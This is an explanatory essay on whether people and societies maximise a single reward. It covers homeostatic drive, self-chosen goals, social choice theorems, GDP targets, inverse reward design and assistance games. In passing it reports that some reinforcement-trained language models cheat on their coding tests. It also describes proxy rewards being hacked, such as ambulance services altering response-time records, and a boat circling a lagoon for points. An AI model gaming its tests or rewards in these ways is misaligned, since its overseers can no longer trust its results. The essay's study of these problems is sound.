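Keramati and Gutkin start from something that biologists can measure. Bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose close to a set point, which is known as homeostasis. Let H be the state of the body, hᵢ the level of each quantity, and hᵢ* its set point. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from where it should be:

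$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

The numbers m and n control how the shortages combine. If both are 2, the drive is an ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Here is what an animal gets from eating one unit of food when n is 4 and m is 2.

| Short of food by | Short of water by | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
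|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

In the model, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, unpleasant to a full one, and less rewarding to one that is also very thirsty. The model also produces caution. An animal that is 3 units short of food gets 5 points from one unit, but an average of only 4 from a coin toss between two units, worth 8 points, and nothing. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats worked harder for food when they were hungrier, and others in which one need suppressed another, as when hunger reduces interest in sex.

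They also prove that an animal maximises this reward by keeping its body as close as possible to the set point. Over an endless future, the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive, D(H₀), is fixed, so if γ is below 1, the return is highest when the discounted total of all later drives is lowest. Without discounting, the return over any period would be the starting drive minus the final one, so an animal could go hungry for weeks without lowering its return, as long as it ate well at the end. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

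The model can explain behaviour that begins before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers showed animals a cue each day and then injected them with ethanol. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned to do the same.

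An experiment on thirst is harder to explain. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then switched off that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount straight to the stomach for the others. Only the animals that could taste the water learned to use the new key, although both deliveries would have relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin therefore also assume that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food or drink will help. This also explains the appeal of saccharin. But the animal is then maximising an estimate, and the proof that it keeps its body in balance holds only if the estimate is right on average.

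The model combines all the body's needs into one number, which is a Markov reward if the state includes the body's condition. Having several needs at once is therefore not evidence against the reward hypothesis. But the reward for a meal changes with every mouthful, so a designer could not reproduce it by giving meals a fixed number of points.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, discuss extending the model beyond the body. People might set themselves financial targets that work like set points, and there is recent evidence that some brain circuits track an animal's social contact much as others track its water. But nobody can measure a financial set point the way a thermometer measures body temperature. If theorists can add a set point for anything a person turns out to want, no behaviour could contradict the model.

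### Limits instead of quantities

An animal that follows Keramati and Gutkin's model will accept being a little colder in exchange for enough food. Hamidi and Deacon think this misrepresents needs that have lethal limits. They agree that a drive function can merge several needs into one reward, but argue that a drive is more like a condition to meet than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a "survival budget".

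Suppose a meadow yields 10 units of food a day with a 2% chance of death, and a thicket yields 2 units with no danger. An animal that will accept an average risk of 1% a day gets the most food by visiting the meadow on half its days, chosen at random, and the thicket on the rest. As in the warehouse, no penalty for risk makes that mixture the single best policy. If the penalty is less than 4 units of food per percentage point of risk, the animal does best by always going to the meadow, and if it is more than 4, by always going to the thicket.

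The argument works only if the limit applies to a probability. A utility function can handle a limit on body temperature itself by giving a very low score to any history in which the animal overheats. It isn't obvious that animals have budgets for probabilities. Natural selection should favour whatever mixture of food and risk leaves the most descendants, which implies some rate of exchange between the two. Hamidi and Deacon describe their case as largely conceptual, and they offer no experiment in which animals keep to such a budget.

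In simulations by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, agents made of several "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. Each self learned to satisfy one need, and the selves competed to choose the next action. This is good evidence that splitting up a reward can make learning easier, but it doesn't show that a single number couldn't express the agent's overall goal.

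### Values that resist ranking

A person who respects a limit still knows which of two options they prefer. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on the more basic problem that virtues such as justice and mercy may not be comparable. A small improvement to one option can show that being unable to compare them differs from being indifferent. Suppose a judge can't say whether a just sentence is better or worse than a merciful one. An indifferent judge would prefer the merciful sentence once it was made slightly kinder, so a judge who still can't rank the two wasn't indifferent.

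Such a judge violates completeness, so no utility function can represent their preferences. One reply is that one sentence is better and the judge hasn't yet worked out which. This is hard to settle by watching what judges do, because a judge has to pass some sentence, and the choice looks the same whether or not it reflects a preference. In 1962 Robert Aumann published a version of utility theory that doesn't require completeness. A person can then have several utility functions and count one option as better only if all of them rank it higher. But when the rankings conflict, the functions give no guidance on which option to choose.

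Hamidi and Deacon see the same kind of incomparability in evolution, which produces species that thrive in different niches and have no overall ranking. They quote the remark that "grass does not preclude grasshoppers". This has little bearing on individual people, because no organism has to choose which species to be, and Hamidi and Deacon themselves hold that evolution has no purposes. The case of the judge is stronger, because one person has to weigh both values in one decision.

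### Goals that people invent

People want some things that have no obvious connection with survival or any weighty value. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in one supermarket car park. To study how people come up with goals, the researchers showed participants a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a score. They collected 98 games, including one that involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

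The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program that calculates a score from a record of what the player did. People reused many familiar parts, such as throwing a ball into a bin. The five most common structures accounted for nearly half of all uses, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system that generates new games in the same programming language, and asked 100 people to rate a selection of games without knowing where each came from. When the system's games were of the same general type as human ones, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human games on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human the game seemed. Games of types that no participant had invented scored worse on several measures.

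Each program is a scalar reward, although it may depend on earlier events, such as whether the player has left the rug. The study therefore suggests that a single number can represent quite rich goals. But the participants were told to invent games with a score, so the study can't show that every goal people invent has a score. It also doesn't explain why someone chooses one game over another.

Children at play often choose goals that make a task harder. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested 38 four- and five-year-olds in two rooms. One room had pencils in a cup within easy reach and more pencils on the wall, some so high that the children had to jump. In the other room, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. Each child fetched something from one room because the experimenter asked for help, and from the other as part of a game.

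| Task | Took the hard way when helping | Took the hard way when playing |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

The difference is clear for the stickers and for the two tasks together, but for the pencils it could be due to chance. The children at play made their goals harder than they needed to be, but then pursued them efficiently rather than behaving randomly. All 13 who chose a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times, and another walked it backwards.

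The children may have been maximising fun by jumping, as a defender of reward maximisation could argue, but that doesn't explain why following a spiral was worth the effort when an adult suggested a game and never when the adult asked for help. The children seem to have adopted a new reward for a few minutes, and a theory of what people optimise has to explain how they picked it.

### Expected prediction error

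Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for picking goals. An agent should look for goals that will turn out better than it expects. Suppose the agent has chosen a goal and receives a reward R for reaching it. For each state s, it also has an estimate, V̂(s), of the return it will get from there. After each step, it can compare how things went with what it expected:

$$\delta_t = R(s_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

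This is the prediction error, which is positive when things go better than expected. The expected prediction error, U, is the discounted sum of all future prediction errors, averaged over chance. Adding the first two shows how it simplifies:

$$\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 \hat V(s_2) - \hat V(s_0)$$

The estimate for s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later estimate as more terms are added, and discounting shrinks the one left at the far end to nothing. What remains is the sum of the discounted rewards minus the agent's original estimate. The average of that sum is V(s), the return the agent can really expect, so

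$$U(s) = V(s) - \hat V(s)$$

For this to work, the agent's estimates have to stay fixed, or change only slowly, while it adds up the errors.

Suppose a child expects a return of 0.9 from walking to the kitchen and 0 from trying to fly by flapping their arms, and is right about both, so both goals have an expected prediction error of 0. The child expects only 0.2 from learning to juggle but would get 0.6, so juggling has an expected prediction error of 0.4 and the child starts to juggle. As the child improves, the estimate rises to 0.6 and juggling loses its appeal. A child who maximised V instead would keep walking to the kitchen.

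While the goal and the estimate stay the same, V̂ is constant, so maximising U also maximises V. The agent therefore pursues a goal efficiently once it has chosen it, as the children did with the spiral. Gershman also describes a version that maximises αV + (1 − α)U, where α is between 0 and 1. With α above 0, an agent that has nothing left to learn still prefers better results to worse ones.

Gershman argues that the idea fits several findings in psychology. Lottery winners are not generally happier than other people, which makes sense if success loses its appeal once it is expected. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower.

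The theory can explain why people sometimes avoid information and sometimes seek it out. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid the genetic test. If their estimates are too optimistic, they can expect the test to bring bad news on average. Pigeons, by contrast, will give up food for information. They preferred an option that delivered food half the time to one that always delivered it, as long as a coloured light showed in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons' estimates were too low, so the light brought good news on average.

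That explanation relies on optimism in one case and pessimism in the other. Gershman argues that the pessimism arises because a long delay between light and food makes the value of the food hard to judge, and pigeons do make this choice mainly when the delay is long. But the theory will fit either result unless researchers measure the estimates separately.

Using U to choose goals is also difficult in practice, because an agent can't calculate V − V̂ for itself. If it knew V, it would correct its estimate. It has to predict which goals will surprise it, perhaps from experience with similar ones. Gershman accepts that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and that nobody has tested whether it can predict which goals people choose or would work with a vast number of possible goals. It is also unknown whether dopamine, which seems to signal prediction errors, plays a causal role in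 the choice.

People can be more persistent than Gershman's theory implies. Gershman cites Bruce Masters, who holds a world record for visiting 46,495 pubs, as an example of someone pursuing an arbitrary goal efficiently. The 40,000th pub probably didn't surprise him much. Gershman's framework allows for persistence, because an agent can keep a goal for a while before choosing again. But the persistence then comes from how often the agent reconsiders, not from expected prediction error.

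### When every need is met

Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model and Gershman's theory make different predictions about what someone does after a good meal and a good night's sleep. In the homeostatic model, when every quantity is at its set point, the drive is 0 and any change to the body is a punishment. Gershman's agent would look for something it hasn't mastered. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that drive can be seen as a kind of surprise, since it is high in bodily states where living animals are rarely found. Their animal avoids this kind of surprise, even though Gershman's agent looks for pleasant surprises.

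Experiments that Gershman cites suggest that people are restless, at least when they are comfortable. Adults and four-year-olds both prefer tasks on which they are improving to tasks that are too easy or too hard. Yoshida and colleagues think the two approaches can be combined, with a reward for curiosity helping a homeostatic agent to explore. A designer would then have to decide how much weight to give curiosity when the agent is hungry.

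Both theories still produce one number at each moment, and so does a game with a score. Unlike a typical designer's reward, that number depends on the person's hunger, expectations or current game as well as on outside events. Gershman points out that one can always treat these inner conditions as part of the state, which turns the theory back into ordinary reinforcement learning. There is therefore strong evidence that people don't maximise a fixed reward for outside events, but much weaker evidence that no scalar reward could describe them. The stronger claim has to rely on Simon's satisficers, on budgets for risk or on the judge who can't compare justice with mercy, and those arguments are mostly conceptual.

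Even a reward that included a person's inner state might not stay accurate for long. Gershman's example is deciding to have a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. A designer who copied a couple's goals perfectly before the birth might have the wrong reward a year later, and the couple might not have been able to predict the right one.

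## What do societies optimise, if anything?

A town council choosing between a library, a park and a swimming pool might want to give each project a score that reflects the whole town's interests. Economists have proved what form the score must take if the town's preferences are to be rational and respect everyone's interests. They have also proved that no acceptable rule can always turn the residents' rankings of the projects into a ranking for the town. The two results are compatible because they start from different information about the residents.

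### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for a single social objective in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions. First, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for any one person satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Second, the ranking by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi proved that the social utility W of an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the utilities of the n individuals:

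$$W(x) = a_1 u_1(x) + a_2 u_2(x) + \dots + a_n u_n(x)$$

where every weight a is positive. Suppose the town has two residents, with these utilities:

| Project | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 |
| Pool | 0 | 10 |
| Library | 5 | 5 |

A coin toss between the park and the pool gives both people an average utility of 5, the same as the library. The toss is therefore as good as the library for each of them, so it must be as good for the town. This puts the library's social utility halfway between the park's and the pool's. The same reasoning works for any odds, so social utility must change in a straight line as individual utilities change, which makes it a weighted sum.

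People who care about equality may object to that step. The library leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the coin toss always gives one of them everything and the other nothing. Anyone who prefers the library for this reason rejects Harsanyi's third condition. Peter Diamond questioned the second condition in 1967. If the park and the pool are equally good for the town, the independence axiom implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving Ann the park, but many people would find the toss fairer.

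Unanimity is also less persuasive when people disagree about the facts. Two neighbours may both want to take a dispute to court because each expects to win. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the world deserve less deference.

### Whose gain counts for how much?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose a bus lane would raise Ann's utility by 3 and lower Bob's by 2. With equal weights, the town should build it. But the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can double all of Bob's utilities without changing his preferences. Bob then loses 4, and with equal weights the town shouldn't build the lane. To choose the weights, someone has to compare Ann's gain with Bob's loss, and watching each of them choose between gambles can't provide that comparison. Anyone who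 averages many people's ratings of a machine's answers, or adds up how much power different people have, makes a similar comparison.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that a utility derived from gambles may not measure wellbeing. Suppose we could measure wellbeing directly, and that everyone is cautious enough about risk that their utility is the square root of their wellbeing. If Ann's wellbeing is 100 and Bob's is 0, their total utility is 10. It is also 10 if each has a wellbeing of 25, although their total wellbeing is then 50 instead of 100. Harsanyi's formula would rank the two outcomes equally, but a utilitarian who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would choose the first.

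Greaves replies that before decision theory nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in wellbeing to be twice as large as another, so Harsanyi could use gambles to define this precisely. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". This is a good defence of Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but the council still has to decide whether people's attitudes to gambles should affect how it shares out public money.

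### A vote that goes round in circles

Harsanyi assumed that an overall ranking exists and worked out its form. Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem dates from 1951, asked whether a rule could produce such a ranking from the rankings of individuals. The trouble shows up with only three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Library | Park | Pool |
| Dev | Park | Pool | Library |
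| Erin | Pool | Library | Park |

Carla and Erin prefer the library to the park, so the library beats the park by two votes to one. Carla and Dev prefer the park to the pool, so the park beats the pool by the same margin. But Dev and Erin prefer the pool to the library, so the pool beats the library. Although each voter has a consistent ranking, the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

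The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Arrow showed that changing the voting system doesn't remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
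- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, fails the last. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. If first place earns four points and last place earns one, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter changes their list to A, C, D, B, then A beats B by 10 to 9, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. A voter could do this dishonestly to help A, and Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that he had designed the scheme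 for honest people.

Cycles don't always occur. If the council is deciding only how much to spend on the library, each resident may have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. But when three selfish people vote on how to divide £100, the votes can cycle forever. Suppose one person gets £60, another gets £40 and the third gets nothing. The person with £40 can propose taking £60 and giving £40 to the person with nothing, and both will vote for the change. The person who now has nothing can then join a new majority in the same way.

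### Is a society the kind of thing that has goals?

The economist James Buchanan thought Arrow was wrong to expect a society to have a consistent ranking. In a 1954 article, quoted on an economics blog (DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*), Buchanan wrote that voting and markets rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility". The Fraser Institute (2023) traces this view to his 1949 work and summarises it as the idea that neither the state nor society is a single sentient creature. If that's right, a voting cycle isn't irrational, just as it isn't irrational for three friends to want to go to different restaurants.

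In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later treated the individuals who take part in politics as the decision-makers, rather than the group, which would need a goal of its own. Buchanan described politics as "a process of compromising our differences", and believed that people live together because it helps them achieve their own aims. He also saw some value in cycles, because they make it harder for one majority to impose its choice permanently.

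Arrow replied in 1963 that a consistent ranking stops the result from depending on how a group reaches it. In the vote between the library, the park and the pool, suppose the council compares two projects and then puts the winner against the third. The project that enters last will win, so whoever sets the order of votes can choose the outcome. Charles Plott later showed that a weaker kind of consistency, which allows cycles involving ties, is enough to prevent this. But Allan Gibbard proved that if Arrow's other conditions still hold, there must be a group whose members can impose any preference they all share and can each block any preference they oppose.

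Buchanan's argument is a strong reason not to assume that a society has a hidden utility function, but it doesn't help the council choose a fair order of votes.

### Sen's escape from Arrow

Arrow's rule can use only people's rankings, so it cannot take account of how badly off anyone is. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, argues that rankings alone are suitable for elections but not for judging a society's welfare. In Sen's example, we can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without an exact measure of happiness.

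Suppose we could compare how well off Carla, Dev and Erin would be with each project:

| Resident | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Dev | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Erin | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Worst-off resident | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The residents rank the projects as before, but the cycle is gone. A council that maximises the total score should build the library, and one that wants the worst-off resident to do as well as possible should build the pool. The second rule requires knowing only who is worse off than whom, which Sen explains is enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough unless we can also compare scores between people.

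Voters can supply some of this information by grading the options. If the numbers in the table were grades, the library's middle grade would be 7 and the other projects' would each be 6. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method based on middle grades, which satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. The method relies on voters meaning the same thing by each grade. If a 7 from Dev might mean the same as a 4 from Erin, the grades contain no more usable information than the rankings.

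Sen's reply shows that a coherent social objective is possible, but there are many to choose from. Once economists allow comparisons between people, Sen says, they face "an embarrassment of riches" in poverty measures alone. The choice between the library and the pool depends on whether the council cares more about the total or about the worst-off resident, which the table doesn't show.

### What should we compare?

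Sen also doubts that happiness is the right thing to compare, because people adapt to hardship. In a survey in Bengal in 1944, after a famine, widows hardly ever reported poor health, while widowers often complained of it. People in the Indian states with the worst health care and schooling typically report the least illness, and people in Kerala, which has some of the best, report the most. A government that maximised reported health could get a better score by keeping people's expectations low.

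Income has a different weakness, because someone who earns more than the poverty line but needs kidney dialysis may be less able to live a decent life than a healthy person who earns less. Sen therefore proposes judging people's position by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. Income still matters, but so do illness, local crime, flooding and anything else that affects what a person can do with money.

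Sen accepts that such comparisons will often be partial. People who disagree about how to weigh health against education may still agree that one person is worse off than another who has more of both. Like the judge who can't compare justice with mercy, a society that relied only on comparisons of this kind would have an incomplete ranking, which no single score could represent, but it could still make some judgments, such as condemning Nero.

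### Gross domestic product as a national score

Governments publish a number that looks like a national score. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. If two neighbours each look after their own children at home, their work adds nothing to GDP. If each instead pays the other £20,000 a year for childcare, GDP rises by £40,000, although the children may get no more care than before.

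Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its national income (*Beyond GDP*, Center for Global Development). In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, 2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland point out that GDP rises when people fell a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when they leave the forest standing or when a woman can walk home at night without fear. Counting the cleanup towards GDP is a bit like rewarding the robot vacuum for collecting dirt it has just tipped out, though people don't usually spill oil to raise GDP.

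In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on better measures. Their 2009 report recommended paying less attention to production and more to people's wellbeing, including how income is distributed. It also recommended tracking separately whether that wellbeing can last. The report compared a single index of current wellbeing and sustainability to a car dial that combines speed and remaining fuel into one number. A driver needs to know both and couldn't work out either from that number.

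In 2024, United Nations member states called for measures to complement GDP, and the Secretary-General appointed an expert group the following year. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon report that the UN's new Beyond GDP framework offers a dashboard of indicators. Some countries already have one. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on the office's 59 annual and seven quarterly measures of wellbeing.

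A dashboard is a vector reward for a country, so someone still has to decide whether, say, better health is worth lower incomes.

Governments don't behave as if they maximised GDP. They limit working hours, pay pensions to people who could still work, and stop companies from building in national parks. Some of these policies may raise GDP in the long run, but it's hard to believe that all of them do, and governments often defend them on other grounds.

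### Eight minutes for an ambulance

Parts of a government can pursue a number much more single-mindedly. In the early 2000s, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Managers who missed important targets risked public criticism and losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in a 2006 study of health targets.

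Reported response times improved a great deal, but inspectors found that about a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" some times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of calls answered in each successive minute should tail off gradually, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. The rules for classifying emergencies also meant that some patients in urgent need had to wait behind less serious cases that fell into the top category.

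The eight-minute target was a proxy reward, and some services hacked it by altering their records. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the alterations made it hard to tell how much, so this doesn't prove that the target did more harm than good. It also doesn't show that English society was optimising ambulance response times, because managers were responding to a target that ministers had set, and patients wanted to survive.

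### Means that suit almost any end

Societies with different values might still pursue the same means. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that any society is likely to develop very efficient ways to transport energy, such as superconducting cables. Energy helps with nearly every goal people might have, even though they don't value conductivity for its own sake.

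Zhou and colleagues offer this as a brief illustration, without data. Most societies will probably want plenty of energy, but that doesn't mean they maximise it. Energy use per person has fallen in Britain since the early 2000s while the economy has grown. Many Amish communities refuse to connect their homes to the electricity grid because they think it would weaken their way of life. A society that treats energy as a means has a reason to stop acquiring more when doing so would harm its other goals too much.

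The total supply of something useful can also be large while many people lack access to it. Sen notes that the Bengal famine of 1943 happened with little or no fall in food production. People starved because they could no longer afford food, for example when wages fell behind prices. Everyone needs food, whatever their goals, yet a government that monitored only the total supply could have missed the famine.

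### Living together without a shared goal

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that a society doesn't need a common objective, even a hidden one. Its members can disagree about fundamental values and still live together because they have ways to resolve conflicts, such as courts, legislatures and norms. The paper defines a norm as behaviour that people encourage, or whose opposite they discourage, through a customary pattern of approval and disapproval. Some norms are written laws, while others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are hard to put into words.

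Traffic laws are a simple example. Drivers don't need to agree on where anyone should go, but they all travel more safely if they stop at red lights. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why people might go along with even a decision they dislike. They may accept a judge's ruling because they think the process was fair, obey a law because the state will enforce it, support a system because it benefits them, or follow established practice.

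This account fits Buchanan's view of politics, and it explains how a society can function without the social ranking that Arrow looked for. The council can hold a vote, build the pool and keep the library's supporters willing to take part next time. Leibo and colleagues think keeping the losers engaged matters as much as assembling a large enough group of winners.

Leibo and colleagues contrast their account with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". The proposal requires people's wishes to converge, at least in part, under these ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues reply that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is good evidence that agreement won't arrive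 soon, but weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's ideal conditions, because nobody has ever been in them.

Leibo and colleagues value stability and "collective flourishing", which a critic could call a social objective of their own. That aim is too vague to serve as a reward function, because two people can both want a peaceful society and disagree about nearly everything it should do. A stable society also isn't necessarily a good one. Leibo and colleagues point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms against talking about politics can hide how unpopular an authoritarian government is. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and others showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often. To criticise such norms, people need a standard other than stability, and Sen's capabilities are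 one candidate.

Norms may offer designers another way to tell a machine what they want. In an example from 2016, a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. Researchers at the time expected to struggle to write a reward that covered every such case. In 2024, Leibo and colleagues argued that a robot controlled by a language model can already distinguish these cases, and that its owner can simply tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. They could still describe the most powerful systems of that time as products of imitating human language rather than of reinforcement learning. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning too, and some of the resulting models cheat on their coding tests. Those models were trained on plenty of text about what people think of cheating, so learning a norm is evidently not enough to make a machine follow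 it.

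## Can the reward be learned from people instead?

Designers who can't write down the right reward could build a machine that infers it from evidence about what people want. The evidence might be a flawed reward that a designer wrote, how someone does a task, or a rater's choice between two answers. To use any of it, the machine needs an assumption about how people's goals lead to what they write, do or choose.

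### A written reward as evidence

The makers of the robot vacuum tested it in a flat without glass and set a penalty of 2 points for every collision. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

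$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true return from pursuing } \tilde r \text{ in the test flat}\big)$$

Here r̃ is the written reward, r* is a candidate for the true one, and β represents how good designers are at their job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate. In the test flat, a 100-point penalty for hitting glass would have worked as well as a 2-point one, so the written reward isn't evidence for one over the other.

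The robot still has to choose a route past a customer's glass cabinet. Suppose it gives the 100-point penalty a probability of 1%. A short route earns 10 points for cleaning but knocks the cabinet once, and a long route earns 6. The short route is worth 7.0 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each plan by its worst score under a sample of likely rewards. If the sample includes the 100-point penalty, the short route scores −90 and the robot takes the long one.

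"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the more realistic version, the reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The test maps were also 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. The robot received 50 numbers describing each square but had no sensor that identified lava, and the designer's reward gave lava an arbitrary score. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

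A robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask its designer questions. The method also requires the true reward to be among the candidates. It assumes that the written reward works wherever the designer tried it, so it could have helped the CoastRunners boat only if OpenAI had chosen the score for other courses without a lagoon to circle in.

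### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts almost optimally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using it to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to seek coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare beans are.

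Their alternative is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as the human acts.

In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this and assumed the person was working alone would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 from the robot's.

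A person can teach a robot what they want only if the robot interprets their actions correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how the robot should interpret an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one. A standard learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the human's next actions, then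 searches for moves that look good given those predictions.

| Assistant | Actions by a simulated human | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, although the researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings.

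The method needs an accurate model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs from 18 recorded games by five people, combined with planning. For language models, they plan to have one model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed the task, which would make the judge's verdict a new proxy. The assistance game also assumes that the person has a fixed goal from the start, which is true of a player with a blueprint but may not be true of a couple expecting a baby.

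### Scores from comparisons

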